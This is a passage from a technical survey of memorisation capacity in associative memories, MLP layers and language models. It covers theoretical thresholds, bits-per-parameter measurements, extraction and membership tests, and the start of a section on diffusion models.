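Vivien Cabannes, Elvis Dohmatob and Alberto Bietti introduced the setting in 2023, with a small, fixed number of possible outputs. Capacity then grows only in proportion to d, because the scores depend on just d numbers per output, however many weights the matrix has. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) restates their result that if the frequency of the i-th most common fact is proportional to i^(−β), the error rate with the best Hebb-type weights falls as d^(−(β−1)). A memory that held only the d most common facts would have the same error rate, up to a constant.

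In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), Eshaan Nichani, Jason Lee and Bietti then gave every input its own output. They proved that Hebb's rule, here W = Σ u eᵀ, recalls every fact if d² exceeds a constant times p(ln p)⁴. The number of facts the matrix can recall therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of weights. But for 10,000 facts the factor (ln p)⁴ is about 7200, so the guarantee is far too loose to predict a capacity.

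### A threshold of one half

A rough count gives the correct growth law. A matrix chosen without regard to the facts ranks any given correct output first with probability 1/p. If the p inputs were independent, it would recall all p facts with probability p^(−p), or e^(−p ln p). Adjusting the matrix's d² weights can offset this small probability. Giorlandino and colleagues conclude that the two effects balance when p ln p is proportional to d², so the natural measure of load is α = p ln p/d².

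To find the constant, they used Gardner's method, which measures the fraction V of weight settings that satisfy every requirement. In the original problem all inputs compete for the same p outputs, and the resulting correlations make the calculation intractable. Giorlandino and colleagues therefore gave each input its own private set of outputs. In this decoupled model, the wrong answers for France are a different list of random vectors from the wrong answers for Japan. As the similarity q of two typical solutions approaches 1, the largest terms are

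(ln V)/d² ≈ (1 − 2α)/(2(1 − q)),

and by the same reasoning as for the perceptron, the solutions disappear at α = ½.

Gardner's formula for a single perceptron gives the same number with a shorter derivation. Each score is a weighted sum of d² products, each an entry of u times an entry of e, so W acts like a perceptron with d² weights. If we scale W so that the wrong scores have a standard deviation of 1, the largest of the p wrong scores is about √(2 ln p). The correct score must exceed this, so the required margin is κ = √(2 ln p). A perceptron with a large margin can store about 1/κ² patterns per weight, which gives p/d² = 1/(2 ln p), or α = ½.

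For d = 1000, the limit is about 46,500 facts, or one fact for every 21 or 22 weights. Picking one output out of p takes log₂ p bits, so the matrix stores 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72, bits per weight at any size. This equals Gardner's limit for very sparse patterns.

The decoupled model was a guess about the original one, and it was not obviously safe, because with 46,500 outputs in 1000 dimensions, the scores for one input are far from independent once the outputs are fixed. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, had independently conjectured the value ½, and in August 2026 they proved it for the original problem. Giorlandino and colleagues then adapted the proof to the decoupled model. AI systems did a substantial part of this work. ChatGPT helped Barnfield and colleagues tighten an earlier pair of bounds, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the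 first version of the proof for the decoupled model.

To show that no matrix works above the threshold, Barnfield and colleagues write each requirement as a matrix A = (uᵢ − uⱼ)eᵢᵀ, where i is the fact and j is a wrong output. W satisfies the requirement if multiplying the matching entries of W and A and adding the products gives a positive number. If some combination of these matrices with positive coefficients equals zero, no W can satisfy every requirement, because the same combination of those numbers would have to be both zero and positive. Barnfield and colleagues construct such a combination for every load above ½.

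Below the threshold, they built a working matrix by storing all the facts with Hebb's rule in most of the d coordinates, then using the remaining coordinates to reinforce only the facts that failed or barely succeeded. This construction is useful for the proof but not in practice. The share of coordinates set aside, 1/(ln p)^(1/8), shrinks to zero as p grows, but at d = 1000 it would still take up 743 coordinates.

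### Why Hebb's rule stops at one eighth

Keep measuring scores in units of the standard deviation of the wrong ones. Under Hebb's rule, the correct scores average d/√p and also have a standard deviation of 1. The lead of a correct score over a wrong one therefore has a standard deviation of √2. There are about p² such leads, and the smallest is about √2 × √(2 ln p²), or √(8 ln p), below the average. All of them are positive only if

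d/√p > √(8 ln p),

which means α < 1/8. Barnfield and colleagues proved that Hebb's rule recalls everything below this load, and they state that the constant cannot be improved for this rule. At d = 1000, the limit is about 13,200 facts.

The best matrix reaches a higher load by reducing the spread of the correct scores, rather than by raising their average. With 46,500 facts, the average correct score under Hebb's rule is 1000/√46,500 = 4.64. This equals √(2 ln p), the level a correct score has to exceed, but the scores have a standard deviation of 1, so about half of them fall below it. The best matrix has about the same average and almost no spread, so nearly every correct score lies just above the highest wrong score. Giorlandino and colleagues saw this in matrices they trained with d = 150. The wrong scores kept their normal distribution, while training pushed the correct ones into a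 narrow band at its upper edge.

Hebb's rule can store many more facts if a few failures are acceptable. The proof by Barnfield and colleagues relies on the share of facts that the rule gets wrong shrinking to zero as the memory grows, at any load below ½. Its limit for recalling almost everything is therefore ½, compared with 1/8 for perfect recall. The share of errors shrinks slowly, though. At d = 1000, the Gaussian estimate is that Hebb's rule recalls about 90% of 30,000 facts and about 60% of 46,500. The rule's capacity can differ by a factor of two or three depending on the share of facts that it must recall.

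### Real matrices hold more than the formula

Giorlandino and colleagues tested whether trained matrices exceed ½ only because their size is finite. At ten sizes from d = 24 to d = 512, they searched for the largest number of facts that training could store without error. A straight line in 1/ln d, fitted to the sizes from d = 180 upwards, extrapolates to 0.50 ± 0.01 for infinite d.

The excess exists mainly because √(2 ln p) overstates the strongest competitor. For 46,500 independent normal values it gives 4.6, while the largest is typically about 4.2, and the error shrinks only as p grows enormously. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more accurate formula,

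d² = p(2 ln p − 3 ln ln p),

plus smaller terms. It comes from a simplified problem in which independent random vectors replace the products of inputs and outputs. In simulations at seven sizes, they took the load at which the trained weights grew largest as the threshold, and a fit gave −2.97 in place of −3.

| d | Weights | Hebb's rule, perfect recall | Best matrix, α = ½ | Best matrix, conjectured formula |
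|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 230 | 755 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 13,200 | 46,500 | 66,700 |
| 4,000 | 16 million | 166,000 | 601,000 | 824,000 |

The simple threshold is more than a third below the conjectured value at d = 100 and about a quarter below it at d = 4000. The last column is also approximate. For example, if the smaller terms added 1 to the bracket, the estimate for d = 1000 would fall by about 6%.

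These figures also assume that training runs long enough. To measure the threshold, Giorlandino and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 passes over the set of facts. A language model is trained on most facts far fewer times, and the capacity it reaches may depend on the training method. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* studies this dependence.

### Products of two thin matrices

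If W is the product of a d × m matrix and an m × d matrix, with m smaller than d, it can carry only m independent directions. Any matrix is a sum of components, each of which picks out one direction in the input and stretches it by a factor called a singular value. In a random d × d matrix, the squares of the m largest singular values make up some fraction of the sum of all the squared singular values. The capacity of W is half that fraction.

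The largest quarter of the components accounts for 62% of the total, which gives a capacity of 0.31. The largest half accounts for 89%, which gives 0.447 by Giorlandino and colleagues' formula, although they print the 0.46 quoted earlier. At d = 1000, these capacities correspond to about 30,200 and 42,000 facts, compared with 46,500 for the full matrix.

The two thin matrices together have 2md entries, so they take less storage than the full matrix only when m is below d/2. At m = d/2 they have d² entries, as many as the full matrix, but their product has less capacity. At m = d/4 they have half as many entries as the full matrix and keep 62% of the load.

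Giorlandino and colleagues proved the formula for the decoupled model and showed that the original problem can reach the same load. Nobody has yet proved that the original problem cannot exceed that load, although the two problems gave indistinguishable results in their simulations.

### When a place near the top is enough

Top-1 recall is a strict requirement for a layer in the middle of a network, because later layers can refine its answer. Barnfield and colleagues also calculated how many facts a matrix can hold if the correct output only has to rank near the top. They take the highest-scoring wrong outputs, a fixed fraction r of all the wrong ones, and require the correct output to score above their average. Any correct output that passes this test ranks in the top fraction r of all outputs.

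For standard normal scores, that average is a fixed number κ, which is 2.67 when r is 1%. Gardner's formula for a perceptron with margin κ gives the capacity, with p/d² in place of patterns per weight.

| Share of outputs on the list, r | Margin κ | Facts per weight | Facts at d = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.246 | 246,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.123 | 123,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.081 | 81,000 |

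For a fixed r, the margin does not depend on p, so the number of facts is proportional to the number of weights, with no logarithm. The top-1 limit has a logarithm because the correct answer must beat its strongest competitor.

With 123,000 outputs, a 1% list still contains 1230 candidates. But the theory predicts better ranks than the test guarantees: at capacity with r = 1%, nearly every correct output should be in the top 0.4%. Simulations with d = 400 and d = 600 followed the predicted boundary closely. It is an open question how the capacity changes when the list has a fixed length, so that r shrinks as p grows.

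### From a matrix to an MLP layer

Most evidence on where transformers keep facts points to their MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process each token separately between attention layers. In current models such a layer typically computes

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ σ(Gx)),

where A and G are m × d matrices, B is d × m, σ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The m products are the activities of the hidden units, here written φ(x).

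In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), their full paper, Garcia and colleagues show that such a layer is equivalent to a Hebbian memory. Choose p inputs xᵢ and let yᵢ be the layer's outputs for them. For any new input z, the layer's output is then the average of yᵢK(xᵢ, z) over the chosen inputs, with

K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(z),

where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the same inputs. The weight K plays the role of the overlap in a Hopfield network, since it measures how strongly the input z activates each stored item.

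The equivalence is exact, but it does not show that training follows Hebb's rule. Since yᵢ = Bφ(xᵢ), the average of yᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀ is BΣ, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ restores B. This works for any layer whose Σ has an inverse, whether or not the layer stores facts. The equivalence is useful because it lets us apply the signal-and-noise argument to a nonlinear layer.

For fact i and a wrong output j, the lead of the correct score splits into two parts:

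signal = (uᵢ − uⱼ)·uᵢ K(eᵢ, eᵢ),

cross-talk = Σ (uᵢ − uⱼ)·uₜ K(eₜ, eᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other facts t. The smallest lead over all facts and wrong outputs is the layer's margin, and the layer stores the facts if the margin is positive.

To calculate it, Garcia and colleagues built a layer without training it. They filled A and G with random numbers, left out σ, and used Hebb's rule to set B to the sum of u φ(e)ᵀ over all facts. K(x, z) is then approximately proportional to the square of the dot product x·z. A dense associative memory with n = 3 weights its patterns in the same way.

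Suppose that all the embeddings have length 1 and random directions. The signal is then about 1. In the cross-talk, K is typically of size 1/√m for an unrelated fact, and the outputs contribute a factor of about 1/√d. Adding p such terms with random signs gives √(p/md), and the worst case among all the comparisons adds a factor of √(ln p). The result is

margin ≥ 1 − C√(p ln p/(md)),

with C a constant. The margin is positive once md exceeds C²p ln p, and the layer has 3md weights. The number of facts therefore grows as the number of weights divided by its logarithm.

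This is the growth law of the single matrix, with md in place of d². The nonlinear layer does not store facts at a faster rate per weight, but it removes a ceiling. A d × d matrix cannot have more than d² weights, while a layer can always have more hidden units. (In this construction the benefit must end eventually, since products of two entries of x supply only d(d + 1)/2 independent features.)

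No other design can improve on the growth law if each weight holds a fixed number of bits. There are p^p ways to assign one of p outputs to each of p inputs, so specifying one takes p log₂ p bits. Garcia and colleagues' construction uses real-valued weights, and with weights of limited precision it needs more bits than this minimum by a further logarithmic factor.

The theory explains how capacity grows with size, but using the construction's constant to predict a trained layer's capacity would give a figure several times too low. In experiments, Garcia and colleagues' most efficient version, which fits A, G and B to the facts by least squares, needed 6 to 10 times as many weights as a layer trained by gradient descent to store the same number of facts. An earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many weights as that version.

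### Embeddings that crowd together

Real embeddings do not point in random directions, and the effect on the limit depends on how they differ from random ones. Giorlandino and colleagues note that stretching a Gaussian cloud of embeddings in some directions leaves the limit at ½, because the matrix can undo the stretch. Clusters are harder to handle, because two nearly identical inputs with different outputs remain nearly identical after any moderate stretch.

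Garcia and colleagues extended their margin bound to arbitrary embeddings. The cross-talk term is now multiplied by three penalties, each equal to about 1 for random embeddings:

- how strongly a query activates the inputs of other facts;
- how much the outputs overlap;
- whether the facts that a query activates by mistake are also the ones with the most confusable outputs.

The signal also shrinks if some outputs are close together. The number of weights needed grows as the square of the combined penalty divided by the signal, so doubling any one penalty quadruples that number. Across a range of artificially crowded embeddings, the bound explained at least 95% of the variation in the measured margins.

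*A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) tests how clustering affects recall in 100 pairs of memories. Each memory held 120 brain MRI slices, encoded by a standard image model. In each pair, one memory held clusters of slices from the same patients, and the other held dispersed slices. Clustering lowered the average similarity between the retrieved and stored vectors by 0.087, and recall was worse in every pair. Average similarity is a more lenient criterion than top-1 recall, which depends on the worst competitor, so clustering could harm top-1 recall more.

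The same theory predicted how large a memory had to be to reach a chosen similarity for two collections of ordinary photographs, using only the measured geometry of the embeddings and no fitted coefficients. Predictions about real models should likewise start by measuring how crowded the embeddings are, then compute the capacity from that measurement. Nobody has yet done this for top-1 recall in a language model.

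### Noisy queries need a margin

An MLP layer in a transformer receives its input from attention, which mixes in traces of other tokens. If this input is off by at most ε and the layer magnifies differences by at most a factor of L, the output moves by at most Lε. The layer still recalls a fact correctly if the fact's margin exceeds Lε times the distance between the correct output and its rival. A barely positive margin is enough only when the input is clean.

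Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial task in which a sequence contains one key among random junk tokens and the transformer must produce the matching value. Adding more junk tokens made the queries noisier. The researchers trained the attention layer first, froze it, and then inserted MLP layers of different widths that they had trained separately on the facts. MLP layers with a small positive margin stored every fact when tested alone, but the complete transformer still made mistakes. It matched the accuracy of the MLP alone only when the margin was well above zero.

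The margin bound gives a rough estimate of how many extra weights this safety requires. To guarantee a margin γ, md must be C²p ln p/(1 − γ)², so guaranteeing a margin of ½ takes four times as many weights as a margin of zero. A capacity measured with clean inputs, as in all the experiments on single matrices, may therefore overstate the capacity a transformer can use, although the growth law is unchanged as long as the noise stays within a fixed limit.

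### If the embeddings can learn

All these limits treat the embeddings as given, whereas a language model trains them together with its other weights. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) showed that a one-layer transformer with learned embeddings can memorise random pairings of subjects with attributes if d grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of facts. For a single matrix with random embeddings, d has to grow much faster, as √(2p ln p).

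The facts still take up room, but in the embeddings instead of the matrix. A table of p embeddings with about ln p entries each contains about p ln p trainable numbers, which is again the growth law of the matrix. Similarly, *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* reports that a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer can solve a factual recall task if either layer has enough weights. A capacity prediction for a whole model therefore has to count all the weights that could hold facts, not just those in one matrix.

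Nobody has derived a constant for a trained nonlinear layer comparable to the ½ for a single matrix. The proofs for MLP layers cover constructed weights in a one-layer transformer, where each fact takes a single lookup, but not models with many layers or questions that combine several facts. For these, the constant has to be measured.

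## Measuring how much language models memorise

A language model's output does not reliably show what it has memorised. A model that adds two numbers correctly may have seen that sum in training, or it may have learned to add. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random strings, where there is nothing to learn except the strings. They found that models of the GPT family store about 3.6 bits per parameter (any trainable number in the model, nearly always a weight). Other measurements range from about 0.5 to 4 bits per parameter, and much of the spread arises because researchers counted different things.

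### Counting bits on random strings

Each string consists of 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2048. Since 2048 is 2¹¹, a token carries 11 bits and a string carries 704. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use these probabilities to encode the string. A token with probability P then takes −log₂ P bits. A model that has learned nothing gives every token a probability of 1/2048, so each takes the full 11 bits. If the model gives the correct token a probability of ½, that token takes 1 bit, 10 fewer than before. The strings are independent, so any reduction in the bits needed for a training string must come from information about that string in the weights.

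The total that the model has memorised is the sum of the savings over the training set. Morris and colleagues repeated the training with larger and larger sets. At first the total grows by 704 bits with each extra string, because the model memorises everything. It then levels off at the model's capacity, which for a model with a million parameters is equivalent to about 5000 complete strings.

The models were GPT-2-style, with one to eight layers and roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and each was trained for a million steps. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter in 16-bit precision and 3.83 in 32-bit. The headline figure of 3.6 comes from a line fitted to the 16-bit results, which ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 for individual models. All of these are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best weights.

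*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the measurement on a 2.2-million-parameter model already trained on Wikipedia text. The model stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the earlier figure for 32-bit precision.

### All of some strings, or a little of each

A model that plateaus at 5000 strings' worth of information may be unable to recite 5000 strings. Tan and colleagues mainly studied LoRA adapters, small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen model. Each adapter adds a product of two thin matrices to some of the model's weight matrices. They trained one adapter with 38,400 weights on sets of 436, 872 and 1744 strings. The total it stored rose only from 109,000 to 121,000 bits, so the stored share of the data fell from 36% to 10%. If the stored bits were spread evenly across the largest set, the adapter held about 70 of the 704 bits in each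 string, far too few to recite any of them.

Measured capacity is lower if nearly all the information must be stored. Tan and colleagues trained another adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. After 16,000 steps it had stored 98% of the information in 800 strings, 93% in 1600 and 54% in 3200, which is 1.0, 1.9 and 2.2 bits per trainable parameter. This adapter's capacity is therefore 2.2 bits per parameter, or 1.0 if it must store nearly all the information.

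Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used a threshold instead of adding up savings. They trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits each, and counted all 100 bits of a string as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly. This gave about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer models and 1 bit for 12-layer models. The method overstates memorisation for strings at the threshold, because predictions that are right 90% of the time convey only about 53 bits per 100 digits, and understates it for strings just below the threshold, which count for nothing.

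### Facts instead of strings

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured knowledge that a model can use. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. These choices amount to 47.6 bits per person, plus a few bits for the name. They used templates to turn the facts into English biographies, and their measurement counted only the tokens that carried facts.

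Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After further training on questions, the models could also answer new ones, such as when a given person was born. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of facts, more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

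In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) represented each fact as three tokens, one each for the subject, relation and object, rather than as an English sentence. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact in a set without error. For sets of 1560 facts or more, these transformers stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

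The lowest figure for fact-like data comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026). Its transformers had only about 5500 to 21,000 parameters and had to learn one random label, out of 115, for each sequence of four random tokens. Capacity grew by 0.785 bits per added parameter, or 0.830 if the fitted line has to pass through zero. A likely reason the figure is low is that training used dropout, which switches off random units, and strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. Both discourage memorisation, but the experiment did not separate their effect from that of the tiny models or the task.

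### Training time and tuning

Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact had appeared 1000 times in varied wording. With 100 appearances, they stored 1 bit per parameter. Tan and colleagues found that measured memorisation was 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000. By then, each further doubling of the number of steps added 2% to 7%.

The last part of the capacity takes by far the longest to fill. For their small transformers, Song and Ye found that the number of passes through the data needed to memorise it is about

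12 e^(11.1f),

where f is the size of the data as a fraction of the model's capacity. Filling a tenth of the capacity takes 37 passes, and filling half takes about 3100. The formula also implies that a larger model memorises the same data faster, since the data fill less of it.

Earlier training also affects how quickly a model memorises. Halfway through training, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones, which the models memorised much faster than the first set. The largest one-layer model learned some of them after one exposure. The rule of 1000 exposures comes from models that started from random weights, so it may not hold when a large model that has already trained on a lot of data is trained on new documents.

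Poor tuning can distort the measured growth rate of the required network size, as well as the constant factor. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters outside the embedding table had to grow roughly as the number of facts to the power 1.5. With a wider hyperparameter search, the width of the network had to grow only as the logarithm of the number of facts.

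### Which parameters count

That logarithm leaves out the parameters in the embedding table, which holds one trainable vector for each token. Leaving them out makes the result look far better than a fixed number of bits per parameter. For 49,920 facts, the narrowest successful model had 4617 parameters outside the table and about 316,000 in it. The facts contain 700,000 bits, which is 152 bits per parameter without the table and 2.2 with it.

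Another experiment by Basareh and colleagues supports including the table in the parameter count. They kept the number of facts at 9216 and changed the vocabulary size. With 9216 subjects and one relation, a width of 6 was enough, and the table held 99% of the parameters. With 96 subjects and 96 relations, the table was small and the width had to be 45. When all parameters are counted, the two models stored 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter, so the ratio hardly changed even though the information moved from one part of the model to another.

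An adapter raises a similar question, because its few trainable weights act through a large frozen model. Tan and colleagues counted only the trainable weights and measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight on their small model. Adapters on the MLP layers stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention layers. On a frozen model with random weights, an adapter stored only 0.71 bits per weight, because the scale of the frozen output layer kept every token's probability below about 2%. The frozen model's lack of training was not the obstacle, since the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight once it had one extra trainable number to rescale the output, more than on the model trained on Wikipedia.

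In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only some of the weights, but the others still store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. Counting all parameters, capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than in ordinary models.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found the same in released models and then used factual questions to estimate the undisclosed sizes of other models. The test has 1400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, many about the founding years of little-known institutions or the work of little-cited researchers. Across 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.91). For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than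 the number active at once.

The estimates are rough, with a 90% prediction interval that runs from one third of the estimated size to three times it, and they are too low for models that decline to answer. Li cites the range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the reason the method should work, but the calibration does not use this range and so cannot confirm it. After accounting for size, Li found no detectable effect of a model's release date on its score, which suggests that newer training methods have not made storing obscure facts much more efficient.

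### Theory beside measurement

The numerical precision of the weights limits how much a network can store. An ideal observer who could read the weights directly would get up to log₂ L bits from a weight with L possible values, or 16 bits from a 16-bit weight (*An attractor neural network architecture with an ultra high information capacity*, 2015). Networks recall far less than this, and Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised measured capacity by only 9%. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of trained models to 8 bits and lost almost no capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it from 2 to 0.7 bits per parameter. Since a 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits, the loss may come from rounding after training, and training with 4-bit weights from the start might avoid some of it.

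The table compares the calculated limits from earlier sections with the measurements. Asterisks mark figures converted from published loads for this comparison. The Hopfield network has two figures because each connection can be counted twice or once. Giorlandino and colleagues calculated the linear memory's limit as ½ nat, which is 0.72 bits (a nat is 1.44 bits).

| Network | What it has to recall | Bits per weight |
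|---|---|---|
| **Calculated** | | |
| Hopfield network, Hebb's rule | Random patterns with 1.6% errors | 0.12 or 0.24* |
| Linear memory, Hebb's rule | Every fact, by top-1 recall | 0.18* |
| Linear memory, best weights | Every fact, by top-1 recall | 0.72* |
| Perceptron, best binary weights | Every random label | 0.83 |
| Perceptron, best real weights | Every random label | 2 |
| Wide ReLU tree, best weights | Every random label | 2.65 |
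| **Measured** | | |
| Transformers, Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings, 90% of digits | 0.5 to 1 |
| Small transformers, Song and Ye | Random labels, partial credit | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| Transformers, Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 100 or 1000 times, partial credit | 1 or 2 |
| Transformers, Basareh and colleagues | Every fact | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| LoRA adapters on a small model, Tan and colleagues | Random strings, partial credit | 2.0 to 3.4 |
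| Fully connected ReLU networks, Geiger and colleagues | Every random label | 2.8 |
| Transformers, Morris and colleagues | Random strings, partial credit | 3.5 to 3.8 |

Some of these numbers are close to theoretical limits that were derived under different conditions. Song and Ye's 0.830 nearly equals the limit for binary weights, but their transformers had 32-bit weights, and a different fit to the same data gives 0.785. Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits equals Gardner's limit for a perceptron, but that limit is the most that any weights could achieve with no errors, whereas the measured figure halves when training is shorter. A transformer can store 3.5 bits without contradicting Gardner's limit of 2, because that limit applies to a single layer of weights with one output, and hidden layers can raise it.

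The figure of 0.72 bits per weight for a linear memory also applies only in the limit of infinite size. For a matrix with a million weights, the formula that Barnfield and colleagues conjectured gives 1.07 bits per weight, so measuring 0.72 in a matrix of that size would contradict the theory.

A convincing test would vary a quantity that should change the limit by a known amount, such as the share of active units in a perceptron's patterns, and check whether the measured capacity changes as predicted. None of the experiments on transformers does this. They support the growth law, however, since capacity rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in nearly all of them. For practical predictions, extrapolating from small models with the intended architecture, data and training schedule is safer than picking a constant from the table.

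### What happens when the data exceed capacity

A language model trained on more random strings than it can fully memorise still memorises the same total amount, but less of each string, whereas a Hopfield network given too many patterns loses all of them. A language model with a million parameters can hold about 3.5 million bits, which is 350 bits of each of 10,000 strings or 35 bits of each of 100,000.

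Some low measurements have simpler explanations than a collapse in memory. On a set of 8 million strings, one of Morris and colleagues' models had stored only 2.0 million bits by the end of training, compared with about 3.6 million on smaller sets. Each string had appeared only about 256 times in training, and they expect the total would have kept rising. The adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B went from 2.2 bits per parameter on 3200 strings to zero on 6400. Before any training on random strings, Qwen needs 1068 bits to encode one, because its predictions are suited to ordinary text. Tan and colleagues count nothing until this number falls below 704, so an adapter may learn a little about every string and still score zero.

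A model trained on real text can learn general patterns instead of memorising each passage. Morris and colleagues trained models on 64-token passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, with duplicates carefully removed. To separate memorisation from knowledge of English, they compared each model with a larger one trained on much more text. When the smaller model encoded a passage in fewer bits than the larger one, they counted the difference as memorisation. As the training set grew, total memorisation rose and then fell, while predictions on new text improved.

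The change came near the point where the information in the data matched the model's capacity. The error on new text rose close to that point and dropped quickly beyond it. Spigler and colleagues had found the same pattern, called double descent, at the jamming transition by changing the size of the network instead of the amount of data. Morris and colleagues mention one explanation, which is that a full model can no longer store passages one by one, so it has to use what they have in common. Similarly, the Hopfield networks that Negri and colleagues studied lost their stored examples before they learned the underlying features.

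This cannot be the whole explanation, because the peak also appears with random strings, which have nothing in common. The model's error on new random strings can fall only because it makes fewer confident wrong guesses.

Models can generalise without first filling their capacity to memorise. Song and Ye trained transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where a short rule gives every answer. Models with ample room to memorise the training examples often learned the rule straight away. Larger models memorised first and learned the rule later, a delay known as grokking. In these experiments, the delay depended more on the speed of learning than on spare capacity. It began at roughly the model size where memorising an equal amount of random data became faster than learning the rule, although this comparison overestimated that size by about 48%.

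### Extraction and membership tests on real text

In an extraction test, researchers give a model the start of a training passage and check whether it continues the passage word for word. Morris and colleagues used the first 32 tokens as the prompt. Models trained on very small sets completed every passage. As the training sets grew, the share of passages completed fell until it matched the share for passages the models had never seen. The remaining successes were text that any good model could predict, so they should not be counted as memorisation.

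Membership tests ask only whether a passage was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model finds it unusually easy to predict. They need less stored information than extraction, and in some cases they scored 0.97 on models from which no passage could be extracted. (The score, called F1, combines missed members with false alarms, and here 0.5 corresponds to guessing.)

Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts this score from the ratio between capacity and data, and tested it on models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

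| Predicted score | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The formula works well at the ends of its range and less well in the middle, where the score changes fastest. The printed version inverts the ratio, which would mean that attacks work best on unlimited data. Dividing data by capacity gives the intended behaviour and roughly reproduces the relative sizes of the data sets in the test.

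If the passages in this test also had 64 tokens, the score falls to 0.55 at about 7 training tokens per parameter. Present-day models train on 100 or more tokens per parameter, so Morris and colleagues conclude that this kind of test cannot work on the average passage in a model's training data. In one of their examples, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has a capacity of about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token.

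Average memorisation can be low even when a model has memorised the passages that matter most. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that commercial language models can reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words. Capacity does not prevent this, because a book of 100,000 tokens would fill only 0.004% of the 29 billion bits, even if each token took 11 bits, as random tokens would. In Nguyen and colleagues' own experiments, where some strings appeared far more often than others, the models memorised strings roughly in order of frequency. A famous text that appears on thousands of web pages would therefore be among the first memorised.

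Tan and colleagues measured how quickly repetition makes a secret recoverable by an attacker. They planted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in an adapter's training data and trained it for three passes. The chance of guessing a number correctly can be calculated from how many of its bits the adapter has not learned.

| Copies in the training data | Bits stored, on average | Typical chance that the model gives the number |
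|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

How much an adapter memorises also depends on the training method. These results are for supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the correct answer. When Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model only when it produces a correct answer itself, the adapter stored none of the secrets because the model never happened to produce them.

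Models store less information about rare facts when the corpus also contains a lot of useless text. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much useless text. For facts that appeared 100 times, the model then stored about 0.05 bits per parameter, 20 times less than without the useless text. Marking the useful documents with a special token at the start reduced this drop to a factor of two. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues more generally that structured knowledge crowds out random facts, so random facts get orders of magnitude less memory than one would expect from the parameter count.

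A model's capacity therefore limits only the total amount of training text it could leak. The risk to a particular document depends mainly on how often it appears in the data and how predictable it is. A developer can check this risk directly by comparing how many bits the model needs to encode the document with how many it needs for similar text that was not in its training data.

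## Testing the prediction of spurious states in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images, video and audio, can also copy their training data. Training adds random noise to each image and teaches a network to remove the noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. This resembles recall in a Hopfield network, and researchers have used this similarity to predict what a diffusion model produces when it has more training images than it can memorise.

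### The ideal denoiser as an associative memory

Suppose the training set contains n images ξ, each a list of d numbers, and noise of standard deviation σ has turned one of them into x. The best guess at the original, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, is a weighted average of all the training images,

Σ w ξ, with w = e^(−|x − ξ|²/2σ²) / Σ e^(−|x − ξ|²/2σ²),

where w is the probability that x came from ξ. A network that fits its training data perfectly computes exactly this average. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, write the corresponding energy as

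E(x) = −2σ² ln Σ e^(−|x − ξ|²/2σ²).

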